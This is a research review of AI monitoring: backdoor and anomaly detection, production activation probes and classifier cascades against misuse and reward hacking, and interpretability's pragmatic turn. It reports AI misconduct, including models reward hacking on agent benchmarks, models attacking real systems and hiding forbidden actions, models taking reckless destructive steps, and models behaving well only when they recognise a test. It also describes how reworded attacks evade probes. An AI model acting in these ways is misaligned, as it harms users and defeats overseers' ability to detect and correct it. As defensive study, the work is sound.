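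A test on quirky addition avoids this problem, because Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". Functional attribution separated the two perfectly. But this version compared all the test answers with one another, used only the two original names and kept the questions at the same difficulty. EleutherAI's detectors, which need far less compute, were also already almost perfect on addition under harder conditions. Language inference or sentiment would be a more informative test, because those detectors struggled on both.

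Functional attribution took about 12 seconds per example on Gemma and 26 seconds on Llama, using one H100 processor and 1,000 changes to the weights. The activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. At 26 seconds each, a million exchanges would occupy one processor for about 300 days. In tests on images, 250 changes worked almost as well as 2,000, so the time for language models might also fall by a factor of about eight.

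Keenan and colleagues suggest first running an activation monitor that takes little compute, then using functional attribution to confirm its alarms. If the first monitor flagged about 10,000 of the million exchanges, the second check would take three days on one processor. However, the second check can't recover what the first one misses. Mahalanobis distance performed close to chance on the profession backdoor, so a first stage based on it would have to flag nearly every exchange to catch most of those cases. The arrangement would save the most computation on simple backdoors, where functional attribution improves detection the least.

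### Planted quirks and natural faults

Researchers plant faults so that they know which mechanism produced each answer, which they need to know to calculate an AUROC. ARC recommended backdoors as a first test for this reason, but warned that they are much more artificial than the distinctions that matter for safety.

The quirky models have one clear advantage over backdoors that produce an insult, because Alice and Bob often give the same answer. On Mistral, the attribution detector averaged 0.844 on questions where they agree and 0.840 where they disagree. The detector therefore doesn't depend on Bob being wrong, which is the aim of mechanistic anomaly detection.

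Detection may still depend on Bob's name. In modular addition, Mistral did not learn to answer noticeably differently for Bob, yet the activation detector separated Bob's prompts from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.999. Fine-tuning had probably taught the model to represent the two groups of names differently without changing its answers. A high score on another task could come from the same difference, and a fault that arises naturally may have no such cue.

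Fine-tuning may also make the two modes easier to separate than natural ones. Johnston and colleagues found that detectors worked well mainly where Alice's and Bob's activations were far apart. They warn that performance on real tasks will differ and could be no better than chance.

ARC listed more natural pairs of mechanisms. For example, a character in a story might answer a question wrongly because the model doesn't know the answer, or because the model has inferred that the character doesn't. In Anthropic's note on role-play, Claude 3.5 Haiku's reply when playing a preschool student was of the second kind. None of the studies here tested a detector on such a pair in a language model.

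Choosing trusted data is also harder when the fault is natural. EleutherAI could trust Alice's easy answers because it had trained the model to give them accurately. A developer can check that a deployed model's answers are correct, but not that the model produced them for an acceptable reason. If a model behaves well during testing and misbehaves later to serve the same hidden aim, one mechanism might produce both behaviours. Christiano hoped that a detector could still distinguish them, because the decision to answer honestly would stay fixed in one case and change in the other. Experiments on the quirky models can't test this, since those models' good behaviour serves no hidden aim.

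Harmless changes are also a problem, because a model may need a new method for a new situation. The science questions give some idea of the risk. The correct answer happened to be "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. Alice's answers to the hard questions were therefore also unlike the trusted data, and no detector in the paper separated them from Bob's with an AUROC above 0.642.

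## The probes that companies deploy

An anomaly detector needs trusted examples of a model working normally, and these are hard to collect for a model in public use. Several AI companies instead gather labelled examples of the behaviour they want to catch and train a probe to recognise it. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Reflection AI have published detailed accounts of probes for misuse, and Goodfire has described probes for models that cheat on their tasks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a reviewer model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

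### From token scores to one alarm

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting cyber misuse. The team developed its probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google has used the findings in probes that it now runs in public versions of Gemini. Cyber misuse is hard to detect because an attacker's request can look very much like a defender's, and both look somewhat like ordinary coding.

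These probes read only the user's input, at one layer near the middle of the model. A linear probe multiplies each token's activation $x_j$ by a learned direction $w$, which gives one score per token. The monitor needs a single score for the whole prompt, and the simplest way to get one is to average:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot x_j.$$

Suppose that harmful tokens score 6, harmless ones score −1, and the monitor raises an alarm when the average score is above 0. A 20-token prompt with ten harmful tokens averages 2.5, so the monitor flags it. If the same ten tokens appear among 990 harmless ones in a longer document, the average falls to −0.93 and the monitor doesn't flag it.

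Taking the highest token score instead gives 6 in both cases. But a single harmless token with a score of 6 then sets off the alarm, and a longer text is more likely to contain one. A rolling window is a compromise in which the monitor averages the scores in every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. The harmful passage still scores 6, while a window containing the harmless token and nine tokens at −1 averages only −0.3.

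The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests is a more elaborate rolling window. A small neural network first transforms each activation. The probe then computes a value $v_j$ for each token and a weight $\alpha_j$, which determines how much that token counts within its window:

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}, \qquad f = \max_t \bar v_t.$$

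The equation shows one of the probe's ten sets of weights. The table compares this design with four others and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify each request. The developers trained all the probes in the table on short prompts only. The long test prompts consisted mostly of computer code, and the ordinary ones among them averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Monitor | Attacks in short prompts missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
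|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest token for each of several heads | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling windows with attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The averaging probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt. An attention probe, which learns a weight for every token, did only slightly better, missing 88% of them. Learned weights can't fully prevent dilution at this length. If ten harmful tokens each get 100 times the weight of an ordinary token, they still supply only about 0.1% of the average in a million-token text. Kramár and colleagues write at one point that attention probes raise too many alarms on long prompts, but in their results this one raised none on ordinary long prompts.

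The moving average failed in the opposite way. At each token it takes half of the new score and half of the previous average, so the influence of earlier scores fades quickly. In the example above, the lone harmless token would still push it up to 2.5. With this average, the probe caught almost all the attacks in long prompts, but it also flagged one in seven ordinary long prompts and three quarters of the harmless conversations about security.

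Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well as the rolling windows. The probe missed 1.3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the ordinary long prompts. But it cost 22 times as much to train, because the activations for texts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the processors' memory.

The design of the probe affected error much more than chance differences between training runs. Picking the best of 100 training runs typically lowered the overall error by 0.3 percentage points, while replacing the averaging probe with the best design lowered it by 3.9. The differences among the best few designs were too small to show which was best. One of these designs came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. It tried about 2,500 designs and arrived by itself at a variant of using the highest-scoring token.

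### Consulting a larger model on the doubtful cases

Google DeepMind estimates that the selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model monitor. The probe adds only a few small multiplications per token because it uses activations that Gemini already computes.

Kramár and colleagues describe the probes as better than language models at this price, but their main results are a little less favourable. On a weighted error that combines missed attacks and false alarms, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.04%, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.21%, and the selected probe 2.64%. Only the small Flash Lite did worse, at 3.71%. Given the wide margins of error, it seems fair to call the probe about as good as the language models, which is still remarkable at a ten-thousandth of the cost.

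The total error weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because ordinary traffic is so much more common. As a result, this monitor's total error was below 3% even though it missed a quarter of the attacks that develop over several turns of conversation.

A cascade combines the two kinds of monitor by setting two thresholds for the probe's score. The system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold and treats those above the upper one as attacks. It sends the rest to the language model, which decides. When the cascade consulted Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of inputs, its error was lower than that of either monitor alone. The probe is almost free, so this cascade costs roughly 8% as much as sending everything to Flash, provided that the doubtful prompts are of typical length. Even at a fiftieth of Flash's cost, a cascade had a lower error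 than Flash. Consulting Flash more often than the optimum made the results worse, which suggests that the probe was right about some clear cases that Flash got wrong. Here too the margins of error overlap.

The cascade doesn't solve the problem of a determined attacker. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, in which someone keeps revising a prompt to get past the defence, and they cite work arguing that this may be impossible. Their test on prompts reworded by another model gives some idea of the difficulty. The selected probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. In a cascade, Flash can correct the probe only when the probe's score falls between the two thresholds, so a reworded attack that scores well below the lower one never reaches Flash.

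The selected probe's false alarms would be manageable for a first stage but not for automatic blocking. It flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions, such as requests to explain a well-known breach.

### Two stages on Anthropic's traffic

Anthropic uses a similar arrangement to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first Constitutional Classifiers were separate language models that checked prompts and replies. They are named after the written rules, or constitution, used to generate their training examples. They increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic.

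In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes could match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model they monitored, with almost no extra computation. The next version put such a probe in front. As Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe it, a linear probe scores every exchange while the model is writing. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines both:

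$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The second stage therefore doesn't overrule the first. A very confident probe can still block an exchange that the classifier considers borderline.

The probe reads all the model's layers at once. It has to score unfinished text, but each training label applies to a whole exchange. Two exchanges might open with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one might then turn to making a weapon. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, because one exchange is labelled "harmful" and the other "harmless".

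Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one stray token can't trigger an alarm. They also weighted the loss towards the tokens with the highest scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score at token $t$, $y$ is the label (1 for harmful), $\tau$ sets how strongly the weights favour high scores, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is the usual penalty for a wrong probability. If $\tau = 1$ and an exchange has three scores of −4, −4 and 3, the last token gets 99.8% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is only about 0.06, because the low scores on the harmless opening barely count. With equal weights the loss would be 2.7, and training would push those two scores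 up. If the exchange is harmless, the high score on the last token produces a loss of about 3.0. Training therefore penalises false alarms heavily, which suits a monitor that stops a reply after a single flag.

Anthropic ran the full system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month starting in December 2025, as a shadow deployment, in which a monitor scores real exchanges without acting on its decisions. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. Some of the exchanges it would have refused may have been real attempts at misuse. Because almost all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, which is far below the rates of most detectors built on entropy or attribution graphs.

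The improvement over 0.38% is less clear than it looks, because most of it seems to have come before the probes. Cunningham and colleagues give production refusal rates for four systems:

| System | Computation, relative to the previous generation | Production traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Previous generation, prompts and replies checked separately | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
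| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The system with the probe refuses slightly more than the two systems before it, but by Anthropic's figures it needs only about a fortieth as much computation as the single exchange classifier and an eighth as much as the cascade without a probe.

Anthropic paid people to attack the system, and they made about 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours. They found one serious weakness, and no method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. Cunningham and colleagues report this as the lowest discovery rate of the four systems. But at the rate for the two-classifier cascade, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 1.7 weaknesses on average, so finding only one could easily be chance. The result is good evidence that this system, which uses less compute, is not much weaker than the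 cascade, but poor evidence that it is stronger.

A test on about 7,000 recorded attack attempts gives better support for combining the two monitors. The probe alone missed about 1.4% of the attacks, close to the rate for the Haiku classifier. The probe and the classifier together did better than either one alone, and better than two classifiers together. They also ranked the attempts less similarly than two classifiers did, so the probe apparently picks up something in the activations that a classifier reading the text misses. Cunningham and colleagues chose how to mix the two scores on the same attempts they used for the test, so the results slightly overstate how well the combination works. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

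### Passage labels for AI agents

An agent's session is harder to monitor than a single question and answer. It can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of requests, reasoning, commands and results, and may include a harmful request that the agent refuses. To stop the agent at the right moment, a monitor has to locate the harm within the session.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe for this purpose at Reflection AI, for the company's language model Beam. At each token, the Iris Cyber Probe takes the 5,120 numbers in one layer's residual stream and reduces them to 64. It uses these to update a running state $u_t$ of 128 numbers:

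$$u_t = (1-g_t)\,u_{t-1} + g_t\,\tilde u_t.$$

The probe uses the current token to compute the proposed new values $\tilde u_t$ and the gate $g_t$, which lies between 0 and 1. An entry with a gate of 0.1 keeps 90% of its old value. A final weighted sum turns the state into a harm score. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, and the computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the session. Each score can reflect earlier tokens, which matters when a command is harmful only because of who owns the machine.

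To produce the training labels, a language model first divides each recorded session into chunks, each with one request, action or explanation. For each chunk, a judge, also a language model, then works through a fixed set of questions about the company's cyber policy. When an answer is uncertain, the judge moves to more specific questions or follows both branches. A chunk gets a label only if every branch the judge follows leads to the same verdict. The rest stay in the training data as context, but the probe isn't scored on them. This procedure gave Alfano and colleagues just over a million labelled chunks.

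To see whether the detailed labels were worth the effort, they trained pairs of otherwise identical probes, one on chunk labels and the other on a single label per session. The scores below are the area under the ROC curve for false positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. In one pair, the probe trained on chunk labels scored 0.900 on harmful requests and 0.863 on harmful assistance from the model, while the probe trained on session labels scored 0.641 and 0.614. On whole sessions, however, the probe trained on session labels scored slightly higher, at 0.958 against 0.947, so a probe can evidently learn that a session contains something harmful without learning where it is.

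The comparison with text monitors shows the same split. The best text monitor at catching harmful passages was Kimi K3, a large open-weight model that received the policy and rated one chunk at a time. Alfano and colleagues set the thresholds of both monitors to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, then tested them on new data.

| | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---:|---:|
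| Harmful passages caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Harmful requests caught, outside test | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Harmless security requests flagged, outside test | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Harmless coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The probe's lead of 20 percentage points applies only to passages. An operator deciding which sessions to review would notice almost no difference. Part of the lead comes from flagging more harmless passages, but not all of it, because the probe also had a higher rescaled AUROC (0.884 versus 0.781).

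The probe also had the advantage of training on a million verdicts from the same judge that determined the right answers in the test, so it could pick up the judge's habits in borderline cases. Kimi K3 had only a written policy and a single call per chunk. On requests from an outside collection, the text monitors were slightly better than the probe at low false positive rates. They also raised fewer alarms on real coding sessions, where the probe flagged 18 of 3,217 and Kimi K3 flagged one. However, the text monitors scored each session as a whole instead of token by token, which gave them fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

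Synthetic data can make a monitor look better than it is. With a stricter threshold, set to flag 1% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 92% of harmful sessions in Reflection AI's simulated campaign but only 73% in data from deployed systems.

Timing matters as much as detection for a monitor that has to intervene. At the 5% setting, the first alarm came during the first harmful passage in 56% of harmful sessions and before it in 10%. In 28% it came later, after the agent or user had completed at least one harmful step, and in 6% there was no alarm. Some of the early alarms may be legitimate, if the session was already heading towards misuse.

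Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that an automated agent from the security company Gray Swan had made on Beam. Of the attempts, 8.27% had succeeded, and 0.56% had succeeded without the probe flagging them by the end of the successful reply. The agent had succeeded at least once on 77 of the 88 harmful tasks, and on 16 of them at least one success went unflagged. The agent got no feedback from the probe, so the replay doesn't measure how well the probe would work against attackers who could adapt to it.

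### What it takes to run a probe on live traffic

Probes require very little arithmetic. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token. A single pass through the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, used as a separate monitor, would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

Most of the practical difficulty is in the software. A server packs tokens from many users' requests into one pass through the model, some from prompts it is still reading and some from replies it is writing, and the arrangement changes at every step. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents an open-source library for running probes, explains that the library must track which row of activations belongs to which request. Otherwise, one user's text could set off an alarm on another user's session.

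The library offers two kinds of probe. An inline probe can stop the reply, so the server has to wait for its score. An asynchronous probe receives its data through a queue and only observes. For an inline probe, the operator also has to decide what the server does if a score arrives late. The server can let the text through unmonitored or block it, in which case a slow probe causes an outage.

Reflection AI measured how much waiting for the probe's scores slows output. It ran Beam on four processors and held back each token until its score arrived. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe on one of those four processors, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. With the probe on a fifth processor of its own, output fell by only 0.6%.

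The second figure doesn't count the extra processor. With it, five processors do slightly less work than four did before, so output per processor falls by about 20%. Unless one scoring processor can serve several copies of the model, an operator would do better to share the existing processors and lose 4.8%. The company measured these figures itself on one benchmark, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic also measured their own cost figures. None of these figures include labeling, which took Reflection AI several language model calls for each of more than a million chunks.

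A separate text monitor does have one practical advantage over a probe, because it can be used with a new model unchanged. A probe works only on the model whose activations it was trained on, so every new version of Gemini, Claude or Beam needs a newly fitted one.

### Probes for cheating

Goodfire's September 2026 probes target reward hacking by the model itself, whereas misuse probes target harmful users. In reward hacking, a model satisfies the measure of success without doing the task, for example by exploiting a bug in the grading program or copying a remembered solution when the instructions forbid it. Goodfire tested three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of attempts.

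The design is simpler than Reflection AI's. It uses a single direction, found by subtracting averages taken from short synthetic examples of code. To check what this direction represents, the researchers looked for the internet texts that activated it most strongly. One passage was about manufacturers who design processors to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another was about an image-processing system that hid information it would need later. Both passages have little in common with the original examples except the idea of gaming a measure, so the direction probably isn't just a response to a quirk of the code.

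The same evidence suggests a source of false alarms. Those texts discuss cheating but aren't examples of it. An agent that reviews someone else's code for rigged tests, or warns its user that a test can be fooled, might also activate the direction and set off an alarm, even though it isn't cheating.

Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that language models miss when reading an agent's written reasoning. It also calls a second language model slow and "prohibitively expensive" for this monitoring. Kramár and colleagues' cascade may offer a compromise, since a probe can reduce the number of sessions the second model has to read.

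When cheating is this common, most alarms from even a mediocre probe would be correct. The same probe might work well for finding faulty tasks during training, where Goodfire proposes to use it, but be nearly useless as an alarm on a service where cheating is rare.

### What a false alarm tells a developer

Probes fall between aggregate statistics and circuits. They take about as little compute as entropy and are aimed at a named target, but they don't explain the mechanism behind what they detect. The practical consequences are easiest to see when a probe gets something wrong.

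Suppose the Gemini probe flags a student's harmless question about a famous breach. The developer can find the ten-token window with the highest score. If that window covers the name of the breach, the developer can substitute other names or reword the question, and see which changes stop the probe from flagging it. Nobody knows what the probe's direction represents, but these tests can still show, for instance, that the probe reacts to the vocabulary of attacks regardless of the question's purpose.

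A linear probe allows one further step. Because the residual stream is a sum, so is the score:

$$w\cdot h_\ell = w\cdot h_0 + \sum_k w\cdot c_k,$$

where $h_0$ is the token's initial vector and $c_k$ is the output of one attention head or MLP up to layer $\ell$. If the total is 6 and one MLP contributes 4, the developer knows where most of the signal entered. That is a starting point for circuit analysis and far short of its result. It doesn't explain why the MLP responded to this question, or whether the model's answer depends on what the MLP wrote. For probes that first pass the activation through a neural network, even this sum no longer holds exactly.

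Probes with memory are even harder to trace. In the Iris Cyber Probe, the score at a token depends on a state built up over the whole session, so the token that triggers the alarm may be a harmless one that followed a suspicious passage. Fitting a probe on sparse autoencoder features would give the developer readable inputs, but it would not give them a mechanism.

Some flags counted as false alarms are correct. At the 5% setting, the Iris Cyber Probe flagged 0.8% of harmless passages in entirely harmless sessions, but 21% of the passages labelled harmless in sessions that also contained harm. Alfano and colleagues read some of the flagged passages from the harmful sessions, and many seemed to contain harmful content that the judge had missed. They had to read the text because the score alone doesn't show whether a flag comes from a labelling error, the lingering effect of an earlier passage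 or a mistake by the probe.

When a probe wrongly flags an example, developers usually add it to the training data with the right label. Kramár and colleagues trained on harmless security questions to prevent such errors, but their selected probe still flagged 6.7% of new ones. Without knowing what the probe responds to, a developer can't predict which other questions the retraining will fix, or whether it will make the probe miss attacks with the same wording. The developer has to test the retrained probe on new harmless questions and new attacks to find out.

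## Why two interpretability teams changed their priorities

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether a probe built on a few features that represent recognisable concepts would work better on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary probe. They expected it to, because it should be less likely to pick up accidental cues in its training data, but the ordinary probe did better. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, and later Anthropic's, moved effort away from explaining whole models through their components and towards tools that might be useful sooner.

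### Readable features against a plain probe

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They fitted their detectors on harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from the Alpaca dataset. To make the task harder, they wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks. They also reworded some harmful-looking requests to make them harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The out-of-distribution test had 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with two jailbreaks and two harmless rewordings that the detectors had not seen.

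The plain probe took a weighted sum of all the entries in an activation at layer 20. Its rival read the features of a sparse autoencoder and could use only $k$ of them. With the pooling method that generally worked best, its score was

$$s = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i \max_t f_{t,i}\Big), \qquad |S| = k,$$

where $f_{t,i}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at token $t$, so each feature counts at its strongest point in the prompt.

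The plain probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Detectors with a single feature were much worse and could not fit the training data. Detectors with about 20 features fitted the training data and handled new prompts of the same kind, but they did worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, where Smith and colleagues had expected them to have an advantage. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

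Some of the shortfall comes from the autoencoder itself, which reproduces activations imperfectly. If $\hat h$ is its reconstruction of an activation $h$ and $e$ is the error, a plain probe's score splits into two parts:

$$w\cdot h = w\cdot \hat h + w\cdot e.$$

A detector built on the features can't use anything that is only in $e$, however well a developer chooses the features. Smith and colleagues measured this loss by fitting probes to $\hat h$. With the original autoencoders, these probes trailed the plain probe by 0.0018 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so a developer who tested only on familiar prompts would hardly have noticed the loss. If those figures are in AUROC, like the other scores, the reconstruction raised the share of wrongly ranked pairs on unfamiliar prompts from about 0.1% to about 5%.

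Smith and colleagues also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that accidental cues may have readable features too. In an early version of the experiment, for example, one of the best features for separating the two collections was readable but useless as a sign of harm. It responded to question marks, and only the harmless collection contained questions.

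Finding the cue was still valuable, because the researchers could then remove such cues from the data. That also helped the plain probe, so the comparison slightly understates what the autoencoder contributed. But a developer may not need an autoencoder to find such cues. Other researchers had found similar faults by reading the texts that most strongly activate a linear probe, and Goodfire later used this check on its probe for cheating.

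The 0.999 score is a poor guide to how well a probe would work in deployment. Both unfamiliar jailbreaks were fixed templates, whereas Google DeepMind's later Gemini probe missed many attacks that another model had reworded. The gap between the two kinds of detector is more informative than the score.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared detectors built on autoencoder features with logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear probe. It used many datasets and several difficult conditions, including scarce data, wrong labels and shifted inputs. The autoencoder detectors did worse on average across the datasets in every condition. This broader comparison is relevant because harmful intent might also have been an unrepresentative task.

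The feature detectors outperformed ordinary methods on some datasets, so Kantamneni and colleagues checked whether a developer would gain from having both. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that combinations including feature detectors did not consistently outperform combinations of ordinary methods alone. This is arguably the more damaging result for monitoring, because a weaker detector can be worth running alongside a stronger one if they catch different cases, as Anthropic's probe and text classifier do. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes the results as "substantially more negative" than those in the researchers' earlier post.

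Smith and colleagues cite some contrary evidence from an Anthropic study, in which feature detectors had a slight advantage at spotting biological misuse, apparently because they took each feature's highest value across the prompt. Probes that learn which tokens to attend to might remove that advantage.

Neither comparison tested a circuit. The researchers chose features because they separated labelled examples, without checking whether the model used those features to produce its answer. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, chose their directions by intervening on the model, and their monitor did better than ordinary probes on most unfamiliar inputs. The 2025 results therefore count against the idea that interpretable components make a detector more robust, but they provide little evidence about components with a confirmed causal role.

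### Google DeepMind's change of method

Smith and colleagues found their result disheartening but would not have changed direction because of it alone. Other groups had reported similarly disappointing results from using autoencoders to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour. Because of all these results, the team gave autoencoder research a lower priority.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* extended this reasoning to the whole field. The team had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering of neural networks and now judged its work by measurable results on "proxy tasks", present-day problems that stand in for the ones it expects with future models. The paper recommends that researchers start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading a model's written reasoning, and develop more elaborate ones only if those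 fail. A team following this rule to build a monitor would try a probe long before a circuit.

The team changed its priorities partly because it was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including its own. Most existing techniques struggled with large models that act as agents over long stretches of text. Autoencoders also left an approximation error that showed no sign of disappearing. The team had spent much of 2024 reducing this error without knowing how useful a given reduction was, and it learned far more once it tested the autoencoders on a task such as detecting harmful intent.

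Experiments that confirm a circuit can also understate a component's importance, because other components may compensate when researchers switch it off. This is called self-repair. Suppose a component adds 4 to the score of the correct answer, and later layers make up 3 of that when it is off. The experiment then shows an effect of 1, and researchers might leave an important component out of the circuit.

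The team's main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found a misalignment rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without needing to find out how the model recognised a test. Autoencoder features did not work better. This was a check before release, where researchers could alter the model freely, so it is only indirect evidence about runtime monitors.

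Google DeepMind still describes reverse-engineering as one of several approaches worth trying, but wants it judged by how much it helps on tasks. It also credits autoencoders with discoveries that nobody knew to look for, including the features for familiar and unfamiliar names. Wiblin, introducing an interview with team member Nanda, said more bluntly that the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead".

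The team acknowledges that a probe can do well on a proxy task by detecting the wrong thing. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score very well on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives strategically.

### Anthropic's update

Anthropic's interpretability team had also aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into readable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The two main intended applications are monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

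The case for the first change is that monitors reading only a model's text now miss more of its reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concludes that monitors that read activations have become more urgent. This is a good argument for looking inside the model, but it doesn't favour circuits in particular, since a probe also reads activations.

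The case for tracing causes comes from incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what information the model was using when it acted and which parts of the situation drove its decision. The team has recently put a lot of work into such investigations.

According to Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the update, Anthropic considers its methods for reading activations too unreliable to be the primary defence, though they can already reveal problems that text monitors miss.

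Some of these tools are fairly simple to run. Anthropic's October 2026 research notes describe an improved Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a computation changes when each input changes slightly. The original lens averages these tables over many token positions, some of which are very noisy. The improved version groups similar activations, averages the tables within each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. The finished lens is a single matrix per layer, so most of the computation happens before the monitor runs.

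Anthropic has also trained models to translate activations into sentences. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that, in one test, these translations indicated that Claude recognised an evaluation in 26% of problems from a common coding benchmark. An operator who received such a sentence as an alarm would find it much easier to read than a probe score. But the sentences can contain false claims and vary with the layer the activations come from, so an investigator has to confirm them by other means.

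The team has kept part of its earlier programme. Lindsey lists basic research on how models think and generalise alongside the two applications. This research now covers several levels of detail instead of only small components.

### Reasons to keep working on mechanisms

Attribution graphs are impractical for a monitor that has to check every sentence a service produces, but reasonable for an investigator studying one transcript of a serious incident. In an investigation, explanation may also matter more than detection, because everyone already knows that something went wrong.

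In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicated awareness that the actions were transgressive. A developer would respond differently to a model that had misunderstood its permissions. Yet readings of a model's internal state don't always reveal the cause of its behavior. After a cybersecurity incident involving the same model, Anthropic searched its training for the source of its biased reasoning and could not identify a single source.

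A controlled exercise offers clearer evidence because the organisers knew the answer. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked teams to find it. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights March 25*, a team with only ordinary outside access failed, and a later comparison found that the most effective techniques were studying the training data and studying autoencoder features. The features therefore helped in an open-ended search, where there are no labelled examples for training a probe. It is less clear that investigators needed them, because studying the training data also worked and the organisers had planted the goal through synthetic documents, which made it easier to trace.

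Studying mechanisms might also reveal failures that nobody has observed. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to estimate how often a model would fail catastrophically from facts about the algorithm it has learned. If a model fails on one prompt in 100 million, a test of a million random prompts has only about a 1% chance of including a failure. A probe trained on examples would likewise have few or no failures to learn from. The method is still only a plan, and its estimate would cover the whole model, so an operator could not use it to decide which exchange to stop.

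Some researchers object to the pragmatic turn on broader grounds. In the comments on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, one person argued that planning for impact within ten years steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. Another replied that most progress is incremental. A long-time critic of the field thought its disappointing results were entirely foreseeable.

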